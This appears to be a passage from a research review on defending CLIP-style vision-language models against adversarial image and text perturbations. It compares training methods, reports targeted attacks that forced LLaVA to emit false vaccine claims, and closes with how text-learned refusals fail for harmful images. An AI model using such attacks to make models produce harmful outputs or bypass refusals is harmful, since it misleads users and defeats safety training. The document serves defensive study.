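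MMCoA minimises the average of two losses. $L_{\text{image}}$ is TeCoA's loss, which pulls each attacked image towards its clean text. $L_{\text{text}}$ does the same job in the opposite direction. For a clean image $x_i$ with the attacked text $\tilde t_i$, it is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(\tilde t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x_i),\psi(\tilde t_k))/\tau}}.$$

Training lowers this loss by bringing an altered cat text and a clean picture of a cat closer together.

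Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the small ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on new images of the same classes, with an attack budget of 1/255 for images and one token for texts.

| | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
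| MMCoA | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

TeCoA barely helped against altered text, so its accuracy under the joint attack stayed low. MMCoA was more accurate than TeCoA under all three attacks. The text attack was much weaker on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The original CLIP was still 79.7% accurate under that attack, and MMCoA's lead over TeCoA under the joint attack was 5 points instead of 18.

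Each loss mainly protects against attacks on its own modality. The ImageNet model trained with $L_{\text{text}}$ alone scored 50.8% under text attack but 3.1% under image attack. Adding $L_{\text{image}}$ lowered the score under text attack to 41.3%, so there is some trade-off between defending against the two attacks. The run with $L_{\text{image}}$ alone is a poor baseline for judging what $L_{\text{text}}$ adds, because it scored 32.6% under image attack, 9 points below the separately tuned TeCoA model, which uses the same loss.

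The attacks were probably too weak. PGD's step size was 1/255, as large as the whole budget, so it could not make fine adjustments to a pixel. On CIFAR-10, a model fine-tuned without adversarial training kept 63.9% accuracy under this attack, which is implausibly high. The joint attack also left the original CLIP with slightly higher accuracy than the image attack did. A well-optimised joint attack would be at least as strong as the image attack, because the attacker can leave the text unchanged. MMCoA's robust accuracy may therefore be well below the reported figures.

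### New datasets bring new class names

Zhou and colleagues then tested the ImageNet-trained models on 14 other datasets. Under joint attack, MMCoA averaged 21.9% and TeCoA 20.5%. Under image attack alone, TeCoA was slightly better. Against text attacks, MMCoA did best of the methods trained on all of ImageNet, but Zhou and colleagues concede that no method made CLIP significantly more robust.

A likely reason is that the training texts hardly vary. Each text puts one of ImageNet's 1,000 class names into the same sentence, and the attacker chooses from ten replacement words. The text encoder can learn which altered sentences go with which pictures without learning to handle altered text in general. That would help on ImageNet, where the test uses the same class names, but do little on datasets of aircraft or flowers.

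Replacing words can change what a sentence means. If an attacker changes "cat" to "dog", the sentence describes a different animal, and a good text encoder should encode it differently. BERT-Attack looks for plausible substitutes but doesn't guarantee that they preserve the meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work in which 56.5% of such word-level attacks changed the meaning. Some of MMCoA's training may therefore make the encoder less sensitive to real differences in meaning.

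### Attacking whole captions

*Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* (Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen, 2024) uses real captions instead of class names. The task is to retrieve the caption for an image and the image for a caption. The paper's method, MAT, first replaces a word in the caption so that it matches the image less well. It then changes the image, with two PGD steps, so that the image matches the altered caption less well, and trains both encoders on the attacked pair with CLIP's contrastive loss.

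Zhou and colleagues had rejected pairing attacked images with attacked texts because they expected it to offer no useful guidance. This pairing worked in MAT, perhaps because changing one word leaves most of a caption intact. Neither team tested the other's method, so it's unclear which pairing is better.

Waseda and colleagues tested MAT on the Flickr30k dataset using SGA, an attack that changes images and captions together, with limits of 2/255 per pixel and one token per caption. Under this attack, CLIP trained with MAT ranked a correct caption first for 36.4% of images and the correct image first for 24.9% of captions. A version of TeCoA adapted to retrieval reached 27.5% and 17.6%, FARE reached 27.1% and 21.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.6% on both measures.

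Random edits to the captions gave most of the benefit of attacking them deliberately. "Random edits" means swapping, inserting or deleting words at random, or replacing them with synonyms. The runs below all used ten PGD steps on the images.

| Change to captions in training | Correct caption first, under attack | Correct image first, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (adapted TeCoA) | 27.5% | 17.6% |
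| Random edits | 36.0% | 23.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 38.5% | 24.7% |

Averaged over the two directions, random edits account for 7.3 of the 9.1 points gained. BERT-Attack added the rest but lowered accuracy on clean inputs by about 4 points compared with random edits. By contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise gave almost no protection against image attacks. Waseda and colleagues point out that an attack that changes one word has few options, so simple edits cover many of them.

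For the images, the choice of attack mattered more. When MAT's two PGD steps pushed each image away from its own original embedding instead of away from the caption, the results fell to 16.2% and 11.6%. This suggests the caption is a useful guide for the attack, but the comparison is flawed because the first of the two steps does nothing unless the attack starts from a random point. An unaltered image is already at its original embedding, where the gradient is zero. FARE attacks images in a similar way with ten steps and did much better.

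### Several captions per image, several images per caption

A photograph usually has many correct captions, and a caption fits many photographs. Training on fixed pairs treats only one caption as correct, so MAT+ adds alternatives. Waseda and colleagues compared six ways of producing them. The table averages their results under the joint attack across the two retrieval directions. ALBEF is another vision-language model.

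| Added data | CLIP, Flickr30k | CLIP, COCO | ALBEF, Flickr30k | ALBEF, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MAT) | 30.7% | 15.0% | 40.0% | 26.2% |
| Randomly edited captions | 33.3% | 15.7% | 37.9% | 26.2% |
| Captions written by a model | 34.1% | 15.7% | 41.9% | 27.9% |
| Captions written by people | 38.9% | 17.9% | 45.9% | 29.9% |
| Randomly distorted images | 30.0% | 15.5% | 40.9% | 26.0% |
| Images generated from the caption | 31.6% | 14.5% | 44.1% | 22.0% |
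| Original images redrawn with the caption | 32.6% | 15.7% | 46.4% | 27.8% |

Human captions helped in every case. Random distortions of the image made little difference, and images generated from the caption alone lowered accuracy on COCO with both models. The best image method was to redraw the original image with an image generator, guided by the caption.

Waseda and colleagues explain the pattern by three properties that added data should have: it should match the image or caption it is paired with, differ enough from the original to teach the model something new, and still resemble the original dataset. Random edits and distortions are made without regard to the paired image or caption, so large changes spoil the match. Generated images match their captions and add variety, but they often look synthetic. Captions can be wrong in far fewer ways than images, so they are easier to vary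 without leaving the original distribution. Robustness kept rising with more human captions, but it could fall with more than two redrawn images per original.

However, the advantage of text comes mostly from the human captions. It is fairer to compare captions written by a model with images redrawn by a model, and neither is consistently better. They tie on COCO, while on Flickr30k captions lead by 1.5 points with CLIP and images lead by 4.5 points with ALBEF. The human captions were also already in both datasets, which come with five per image, but the basic version of MAT used only the first.

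Waseda and colleagues tested whether the extra data helped simply by being more data. They started from 30,000 COCO pairs and made 60,000 additional images and captions. Adding these as separate one-to-one pairs raised average accuracy under joint attack by 4.0 points. Linking each original to all of its variants, as MAT+ does, raised it by another 0.8 points. They present this as confirmation that one-to-many pairing matters, but by these figures most of the gain in robustness comes from the extra data. On clean inputs, the pairing itself added 3.5 points.

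### Hardening the text encoder by itself

LEAF, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, trains the text encoder separately from the image encoder. It applies FARE's loss to text, training the encoder so that after an attacker changes, adds or removes one character, the text keeps the embedding that the original encoder gave the intact version. This training uses no images, so LEAF is a useful comparison for methods that use images to supervise text.

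The attack has to be fast enough to run at every training step. LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position. This takes about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 118 seconds for a stronger search. Encoders trained with the two methods were almost equally robust (59.8% and 60.2%).

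The attack must not create new English words. A one-character edit can turn "bear" into "beer" or "bananas" into "bandanas", and an encoder trained to ignore those edits would confuse the things these words name. Without this rule, accuracy on attacked text was 3 points higher, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the rule, it fell only to 72.6%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested text classification by reversing CLIP's usual zero-shot method of matching an image to text labels. CLIP sorted news articles into four topics by comparing each article with one picture per topic. The attacker could change one character of an article or, in tests on ImageNet pictures, each pixel by up to 2/255.

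| Hardened encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Adding LEAF to FARE raised accuracy on attacked articles by 18.7 points. It lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on clean ImageNet images and 1.6 points on attacked ones, because the class names also pass through the text encoder. With a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, clean ImageNet accuracy didn't change.

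Here too, random changes supplied much of the benefit. Training with one random character change per sentence, without searching for a harmful one, raised accuracy on attacked articles by 9.9 points, about half of the gain with the search. The search mattered more than it did for Waseda and colleagues' word changes.

In the image search described at the start of the section, the model with both encoders hardened found the right photograph for 45.1% of queries with one changed character, up from 37.3%, and for 40.2% of queries with two, up from 30.7%. Its accuracy on intact queries fell by less than half a percentage point. The larger ViT-g/14 model lost 4.7 points on intact queries, though some of that loss may come from its hardened image encoder.

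LEAF's training on 80,000 varied web captions gave protection that carried over to news articles, while MMCoA's training on 1,000 fixed sentences gave little protection for new class names. The comparison is loose because the attacks differ, but it suggests that varied text matters more here than supervision from images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't test attacks that change image and text together, and warn that such attacks might still succeed.

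### When the other inputs are intact

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, found that an attack on one input can make an ordinary model fail even when its other inputs about the same scene still support the right answer. They built models with three inputs and attacked one at a time. A model that recognised kitchen actions from video frames, motion and sound identified the verb, such as "cut", in 59.0% of clips. An attack on any one input reduced this to 0.2% or less. Models that never received the attacked input scored between 50.0% and 55.8%, so the other two inputs contained enough information to identify the verb in at least half of the clips.

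Averaging the predictions from separate models, one per input, also failed. An attacker who controls one input can outweigh the others by producing an extreme score. For example, if two intact inputs each favour the right answer by 2 points and the attacker pushes the third to −7, the average is −1 and the wrong answer wins.

Their defence trains a small network to compare the features of all the inputs and estimate which one, if any, doesn't match the others. The model then gives more weight to a combination that leaves that input out. In the kitchen task, verb accuracy rose to between 46.5% and 48.5% against attackers who knew about the defence. In a driving task with a camera image and two depth maps, the network identified the attacked input more than 93% of the time. Average precision for cars under attack was at least 85.1, compared with as little as 1.6 without the defence. The inputs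 in the kitchen task overlap less, which makes a mismatch harder to detect.

These defences use the agreement between intact inputs to guide training. This is harder with only one image and one caption, because a mismatch between them isn't enough to tell which one an attacker has changed.

Inputs also differ in how easily an attacker can exploit them. VARMAT, from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, estimates this for each input $m$ by multiplying the size of its features $x_m$ by the size of the loss gradient:

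$$v_m = \|\nabla_{x_m}L\|\cdot\|x_m\|.$$

The product of feature size and gradient approximates how much the loss would rise if an attacker changed the features by a fixed proportion. If the image features have a size of 10 and a gradient of 0.4, the score is 4. Text features with a size of 20 and a gradient of 0.1 score 2, so the image is twice as vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues use these scores to build a stronger attack that puts more of its allowed perturbation into the more vulnerable input.

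For training, they add a penalty on the gradients, $\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|$. They leave out the feature sizes because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its features towards zero. They expect the penalty to concentrate on vulnerable inputs, but the formula doesn't build in this emphasis, since $\beta$ is the same for every input.

Zhang and colleagues report robustness improvements of 12.7%, 22.2% and 11.2% on three datasets, but the attacks changed encoded features rather than pixels, sounds or words. Attacking features lets one method treat every kind of input the same way, but some of the altered features may not correspond to any real input. VARMAT's attack also skips the encoder, which an attack on the raw input would pass through.

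### Sound, video and thermal images

*RLBind* (2025) extends text-guided adversarial training to LanguageBind, a model that places images, video, sound and thermal images in one embedding space with text as the common reference. RLBind first trains the visual encoder to give clean and attacked inputs similar embeddings, much as FARE does. It then pulls both embeddings towards that of the matching text and aligns the classes across modalities. The paper reports higher accuracy than LanguageBind and standard fine-tuning on clean and attacked inputs of all four kinds.

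This suggests that text can serve as a fixed target for inputs besides photographs, which is plausible because LanguageBind had already matched those inputs to text. RLBind extends TeCoA's kind of guidance to these new inputs but uses only clean text, so protecting against altered text, as MMCoA, MAT and LEAF aim to do, remains a separate problem.

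## Whether robustness carries over to captioning and question answering

Most of the robustness scores so far come from zero-shot classification, but many people use CLIP's image encoder inside a large vision-language model. In LLaVA, an open model of this kind, the encoder turns the picture into features, a small connecting network converts the features into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Training updated only the other two parts and kept CLIP frozen, so anyone can swap in a hardened copy of the encoder and leave the rest unchanged.

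The attacks in this section test the resulting model by changing the image. They use gradients computed from the words of the answer back to the pixels, so they target the whole model rather than just the encoder.

### The original CLIP, TeCoA and FARE in LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B, which share an image encoder but have different language models. They replaced the encoder with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet using either TeCoA, which pulls attacked images towards their class names, or FARE, which keeps image embeddings close to the original ones. The fine-tuning did not use captions or questions.

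For each photograph, the attacker ran 100 steps of self-adjusting PGD against each of five human captions, then ran a slower, more precise attack on the pictures that still had reasonable captions. The table shows LLaVA's results on COCO captions and ordinary VQA v2 questions. The caption score, CIDEr, measures overlap with human captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder (training budget) | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 |
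|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

Some robustness carried over to both tasks. FARE was better than TeCoA on every clean measure and usually led on attacked captions, but the two were about equal on attacked questions. FARE's lead on attacked captions was smaller in OpenFlamingo. With encoders trained at 2/255, FARE scored 34.2 to TeCoA's 31.6 under attack at 2/255 and fell slightly behind at 4/255.

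The question-answering scores need a baseline. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, a network given only the question scored 43.0% on VQA v2. Every attacked model in the table scored lower, so some of the remaining correct answers may come from the wording of the question. Running the same questions with a blank picture would show how many.

Hardening also reduced accuracy more on tasks that need fine detail. With FARE trained at 4/255, accuracy fell by about 8% of its original value on clean VQA v2 questions and by about 26%, from 37.1% to 27.6%, on TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in pictures.

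Protection against targeted attacks was much more complete. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six exact sentences, such as false claims about vaccines, using 25 pictures per sentence and 10,000 attack steps. With the original CLIP, every attempt succeeded. With either encoder trained at 4/255, none of the 150 attempts succeeded at a budget of 4/255. With encoders trained at 2/255, five succeeded against TeCoA and three against FARE.

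The quality of the captions matters as well as the success rate of a targeted attack, because a model can resist the attack and still describe the picture wrongly. For example, a model whose captions didn't depend on the picture would resist the attack perfectly.

Replacing the encoder also stopped attacks prepared on a different model. When both models used the original CLIP, pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. With FARE trained at 2/255 as its encoder, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same pictures. This helps against an attacker who knows only the original encoder, but the FARE encoders are public, so an attacker could prepare pictures on those instead.

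Hardening made LLaVA worse at judging which objects are present in unaltered pictures. POPE tests for hallucination with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a knife in the image. LLaVA's score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. With training at 4/255, the scores were lower still, at 76.3 for FARE and 72.2 for TeCoA. Not all of these errors are hallucinations in the usual sense, because POPE also counts missed objects as errors.

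### Why a familiar encoder fits better

LLaVA's connecting network learned to process the original CLIP's features. Suppose one of its outputs is the first feature minus half the second. An image with the features (3, 4) gives 1. If hardening changes the features to (3.1, 4), the output becomes 1.1, which probably won't affect the language model much. If hardening doubles them to (6, 8), the output doubles to 2. TeCoA's loss doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on an embedding's length.

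When trained at 4/255, as at 2/255, TeCoA moved clean embeddings much further than FARE did. The average squared distance was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE, rising to 335.0 and 81.9 under attack. TeCoA's embeddings were therefore fairly stable under attack, but they were already far from those the connecting network was trained on. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the connection could fix the problem with length, but would take more computation.

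The explanation has a gap, because FARE's loss covers only the encoder's final embedding of the whole image, while LLaVA uses the features of every image patch from the second-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues found in early experiments that including all the patches in the loss brought no improvement. Preserving the final embedding apparently keeps the patch features close enough to their original values, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

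*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) supports the general idea with a larger comparison. It tests seven hardened versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 in LLaVA-1.5 7B, again without retraining the rest of the model. All perturbation budgets were 2/255. The classification column gives average robust accuracy on 16 datasets. The attack on LLaVA is an ensemble based on earlier work by Schlarmann and Hein.

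| | Classification, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.0% | 101.9 | 40.4 | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 40.3% | 100.1 | 42.1 | 63.1% | 41.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 43.4% | 93.1 | 35.8 | 62.8% | 39.1% |
| AGFT | 46.8% | 102.9 | 38.4 | 63.9% | 39.5% |
| FARE | 45.0% | 115.7 | 70.1 | 67.9% | 50.7% |
| QT-AFT | 45.4% | 117.9 | 71.3 | 68.4% | 49.9% |
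| TRAG | 49.5% | 116.2 | 73.5 | 69.3% | 51.1% |

AGFT was more robust than FARE in classification, but its captions scored 32 points lower under attack. FARE, QT-AFT and TRAG, which all penalise movement away from the original embedding, did far better in LLaVA than the other four methods. AGFT and PMG-AFT match predictions, which leaves the features freer to change.

TRAG's result also suggests that an embedding's direction matters more than its length. TRAG's penalty applies to embeddings scaled to length 1, so it doesn't prevent changes in their original length, yet its encoder worked as well in LLaVA as FARE's. But the lengths may have changed little anyway.

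The training schedule may explain part of the difference between methods. In the paper's ViT-B/32 tests, the four methods that did badly in LLaVA were the ones that made the most passes through ImageNet, which gives features more time to drift. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE for two passes each, FARE led TeCoA by 9 points in captioning attacked images at 2/255, compared with 30 points in this paper.

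TRAG's lead over FARE is small except on COCO captions. Under the ensemble attack, the lead was 3.4 points on COCO, 1.4 on Flickr30k captions, 0.4 on VQA v2 and 0.1 on TextVQA. The ensemble attack also seems not to have been fully effective on question answering, because TRAG scored 51.1% on VQA v2 under it and only 48.7% under plain self-adjusting PGD, which should have been the weaker attack. FARE's caption score under attack was 70.1, much higher than the 53.6 that Schlarmann and colleagues measured at the same budget, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

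### TRAG in image search

Retrieval doesn't require connecting the encoder to a new language model. The TRAG researchers fine-tuned CLIP and two similar models, CoCa and SigLIP, on captioned web images, then attacked photographs with PGD at 2/255. The table gives the share of COCO photographs for which each model ranked a correct caption first.

| | Original, clean | Original, attacked | TRAG, clean | TRAG, attacked | Best earlier method, attacked |
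|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 53.2% | 0.1% | 49.2% | 31.0% | 29.8% (AGFT) |
| CoCa ViT-L/14 | 62.9% | 3.3% | 60.0% | 42.2% | 38.1% (QT-AFT) |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 63.9% | 0.5% | 59.7% | 37.9% | 35.0% (AGFT) |

TRAG beat the other hardened models in both search directions, with and without attacks, even though its penalty used only the 1,000 ImageNet class names as anchor texts. AGFT came second in two rows of this table, so preserving predictions seems to hurt retrieval less than it hurts LLaVA. This makes sense because retrieval, like classification, depends only on similarities between images and texts.

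The researchers also attacked the text. They scored each method on Flickr30k by averaging how often CLIP ranked a correct caption first and how often it placed one in the top ten. TRAG scored 54.2% under BERT-Attack, which changed only the captions, and 61.8% under Co-Attack, which changed both images and captions. As with the original CLIP in the MMCoA tests, the joint attack did less damage than an attack on one input alone, so it was either poorly optimised or ran under tighter limits. TRAG led the other methods by 1.1 and 2.8 points respectively, but all of them left the text encoder undefended.

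### Building robustness in from the start

Short fine-tuning has to preserve CLIP's existing abilities while changing its features, and it uses only ImageNet. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an image encoder from scratch to resist attacks. Their model, ΔCLIP, learned to match attacked web images with their captions, half of which were original web texts and half written by a model. They kept the text encoder, already trained on clean data, frozen.

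Wang and colleagues trained on about 5.8 billion image samples, over 2,000 times as many as FARE's two passes through ImageNet. To save computation, they used small images and two attack steps for most of the training, then larger images and up to four steps. Training still took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The TRAG researchers fine-tuned the small ViT-B/32 on two graphics cards in three hours with FARE and just over four with TRAG.

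Wang and colleagues then trained a LLaVA model around ΔCLIP. In a further version, Δ²LLaVA, they attacked the pictures during this stage as well. For a picture $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x+\delta,\ y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and the question is left out for simplicity. The attacker changes the picture to make the correct next word less likely, and training makes it more likely again. When Wang and colleagues tried this with the original CLIP encoder, the model collapsed, so the robust pretraining seems to have been necessary.

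| | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA, TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| LLaVA, FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary LLaVA training | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
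| ΔCLIP, attacks at 8/255 in LLaVA training | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

ΔCLIP has a very large advantage and loses little on clean images. It scored 59.6% on question answering under attack at 4/255, well above what was possible from the wording of the questions alone in Agrawal and colleagues' test. The second round of adversarial training helped most at 8/255 but lowered scores on clean images.

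The models compared differ in much more than the length of adversarial training. ΔCLIP is a larger network, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels instead of 224 by 224, and was trained on different data. LLaVA was also trained to use its features. Resolution matters a lot for reading text. ΔCLIP beat the lower-resolution original CLIP on TextVQA by 42.7% to 37.0%, but in a separate test at equal resolution the original led by 46.1% to 45.1%. Retraining LLaVA with a FARE encoder of the same size and resolution as ΔCLIP would help show how much the pretraining contributed.

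Classification results suggest that the variety of the training data mattered. At 4/255, ΔCLIP recognised 88.0% of car models and FARE 12.7%. On satellite images, ΔCLIP scored 5.0% and FARE 11.1%. AdvFLYP, which fine-tuned CLIP on web images, also did well on car models and poorly on satellite images.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) reused two large encoders that other researchers had already trained on web data and ImageNet to resist attacks, instead of pretraining their own. To check whether robust encoders could work with language, they first fitted one linear layer to convert an encoder's features into CLIP's. Smaller encoders trained only on ImageNet lost much of their robustness in the conversion, while the two large ones kept most of it.

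They then trained LLaVA around each large encoder. With the larger one, captions scored 76.6 under attack at 4/255, compared with 35.1 for FARE. But FARE scored higher on clean captions (117.3 to 110.4) and clean TextVQA questions (33.4% to 24.3%). So unlike ΔCLIP, these encoders lost some ordinary performance in becoming more robust.

ΔCLIP and the encoders that Malik and colleagues reused were both pretrained with text as a target. Neither paper compares this pretraining with equally large adversarial pretraining on images alone, so the results are clearer evidence that scale and variety improve robustness than that language does.

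### Larger budgets, weak links and newer models

A robust encoder was not enough by itself when Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks at 16/255, four times the budget used to train the TeCoA and FARE encoders. They tried six target sentences on ten pictures each. The attack succeeded in 65.0% of attempts with FARE, 55.0% with ΔCLIP and ordinary LLaVA training, and 26.7% with TeCoA. When LLaVA's own training had included attacks at 8/255, the attack succeeded in 3.3% of attempts (two of 60).

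Even the best model gave poor captions under this attack, scoring 37.0 compared with 107.8 at 4/255. TeCoA's apparent advantage over FARE may be misleading, since Wang and colleagues suspect that the TeCoA model often ignores the picture when it answers. The altered pictures also began to show fragments of the attacker's sentence. The attack then works partly by writing text in the picture, and training on small pixel changes may not be the right defence.

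Adding a second encoder can undo the protection. Malik and colleagues combined their larger robust encoder with the original CLIP, which raised the clean caption score from 110.4 to 125.9. But under a lighter attack at 4/255, the score fell from 93.2 to 18.1 because the attacker could exploit the undefended encoder.

They also tried changing the prompt. Warning the model that the picture might contain an adversarial perturbation raised the caption score under attack from 76.8 to 78.9, but starting the prompt with a random sentence raised it to 87.7. The warning's meaning therefore can't explain its benefit. A change in wording may disturb a perturbation that the attacker tuned to another prompt.

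Schlarmann and colleagues designed their attacks to break undefended models, and the later studies largely reused or adapted them. These attacks use gradients through the whole system, but a method designed to exploit the weaknesses of hardened encoders might do more damage. The untargeted tests also didn't include perturbations larger than 8/255.

All four studies relied mainly on LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model from 2023. Schlarmann and colleagues also put their encoders into the 13B version, where FARE trained at 2/255 scored 111.9 on clean captions and the original CLIP scored 119.1. They didn't attack the 13B version because doing so would have taken too much computation. They expect FARE to work on newer models whose developers train the encoder and language model together, if the encoder is hardened afterwards, but they did not try this.

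## Whether safety training in text protects against harmful images

A vision-language model such as LLaVA usually inherits its refusals from its language model, which learned from text to refuse harmful requests. Developers then connect an image encoder and train the combined model on pictures with descriptions and questions, few of which are harmful. It's unclear whether the model will still refuse when someone shows it harmful content in a picture instead of typing it, even if nobody has altered the pixels as the attackers in the previous section did.

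Two 2024 studies seem to disagree. One found that refusals of text barely carried over to images, and the other found that training on text alone greatly reduced harmful answers to requests with images.

### The same content as text and as a picture

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 20,531 pictures of alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives, insulting gestures, blood or pornography from two datasets of harmful images. They used an existing vision-language model to write a caption for each picture, so that each image had a text with roughly the same meaning. They asked each model they were testing to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption, and used another language model to judge whether the response was toxic. The table shows the share of non-toxic responses, which Xu and colleagues treat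 as refusals, averaged over the seven topics.

| | Language model alone, text | Vision-language model, text | Vision-language model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral-7B) | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (Qwen-7B) | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

Adding an image encoder hardly changed how often the models refused text, but they almost never refused the same content in a picture. Refusal rates for text ranged from 7.1% for InstructBLIP on blood to 88.7% for Qwen-VL-Chat on knives, so some of these models had little safety behaviour to transfer to images.

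Many of the pictures are also fairly innocent. LLaVA-1.6 passed the test on only 0.25% of the alcohol pictures, so the judge must have counted nearly every description as toxic, even though describing a man drinking beer harms nobody. A low score on this test therefore doesn't mean that a model would help someone do harm. The gap between text and images is still informative, because the same judge scored captions on the same topics.

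### Where the refusal gets lost

Xu and colleagues looked for the cause in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each of its layers. Normally only the last layer's hidden states are converted into probabilities for the next word. The researchers converted every layer's and computed how much each word $x$ gained from one layer to the next:

$$D_j(x) = \log\frac{P_j(x)}{P_{j-1}(x)}.$$

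If the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.1% to 5% between two layers, its gain is ln 50, or 3.9. The refusal starts at the first layer where an apologetic word gains more than any other word in the vocabulary. At about the same layers, the model paid most attention to the harmful words in the text. Hiding those words at these layers reduced refusals more than hiding them at others.

The researchers then compared the hidden states of each picture with those of its caption. At the layers where refusals start, their similarity was much lower than CLIP's score for the same pairs. They concluded that these layers represent the picture's meaning incorrectly, so the model doesn't detect that the picture is harmful. To test this, they added the caption's average hidden state to the picture's hidden states. The model then refused harmful pictures more often, and the increase was largest when they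 made the change at those layers.

This test shows that the model can still refuse when a picture is present. It doesn't establish that poor alignment caused the failure, because adding the caption's hidden state also gives the model the harmful text in another form. The models may instead have learned from hundreds of thousands of ordinary examples to always answer questions about pictures. The comparison with CLIP is also rough, since similarities from two models may not be on the same scale.

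### Text-guided alignment

Their remedy, text-guided alignment, trains the hidden states of an image to resemble those of a text with the same meaning. It is unrelated to TGA-ZSR, the method for keeping CLIP's attention maps in place. For every training image, a vision-language model writes a caption, and a search model retrieves a related text from a large collection. The model receives the retrieved text together with the image and the usual instruction. Let $I_j$, $C_j$ and $R_j$ be the average hidden states of the image, the caption and the retrieved text at layer $j$. The added loss is

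$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_j\Big(-\cos(I_j,C_j)+\log\big[1+e^{-(\cos(I_j,C_j)-\cos(R_j,C_j))}\big]\Big).$$

The left-hand term pulls the image towards its caption. The right-hand term pushes the image to be closer to the caption than the retrieved text is, so that the model doesn't simply copy the retrieved text. Suppose that at one layer the image's similarity to the caption is 0.4 and the retrieved text's is 0.6. The loss is −0.4 + 0.80 = 0.40. If the image's similarity rises to 0.7, the loss falls to −0.7 + 0.64 = −0.06. Training adds this loss to the usual loss for predicting the answer.

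Xu and colleagues trained a model this way from Mistral-7B, using LLaVA-1.5's training data. The table compares its refusals of harmful images with those of several alternatives, again averaged over the topics.

| | Harmful images refused |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral-7B) | 0.9% |
| Language model with extra safety training in text | 7.8% |
| ECSO | 19.0% |
| Text-guided alignment | 21.2% |
| Separate image filter | 40.2% |

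The new model's refusal rate ranged from 9.5% for pictures of blood to 30.8% for pictures of guns. Its average was about 63% of Mistral's refusal rate for the captions, so much of the behaviour carried over, but Mistral refused only a third of the captions. ECSO, which checks a model's response for safety and converts images to text, did almost as well. The filter is an image classifier trained on harmful and normal pictures. Xu and colleagues call its score an upper bound, which is odd because Qwen-VL-Chat refused 74.6% of the captions.

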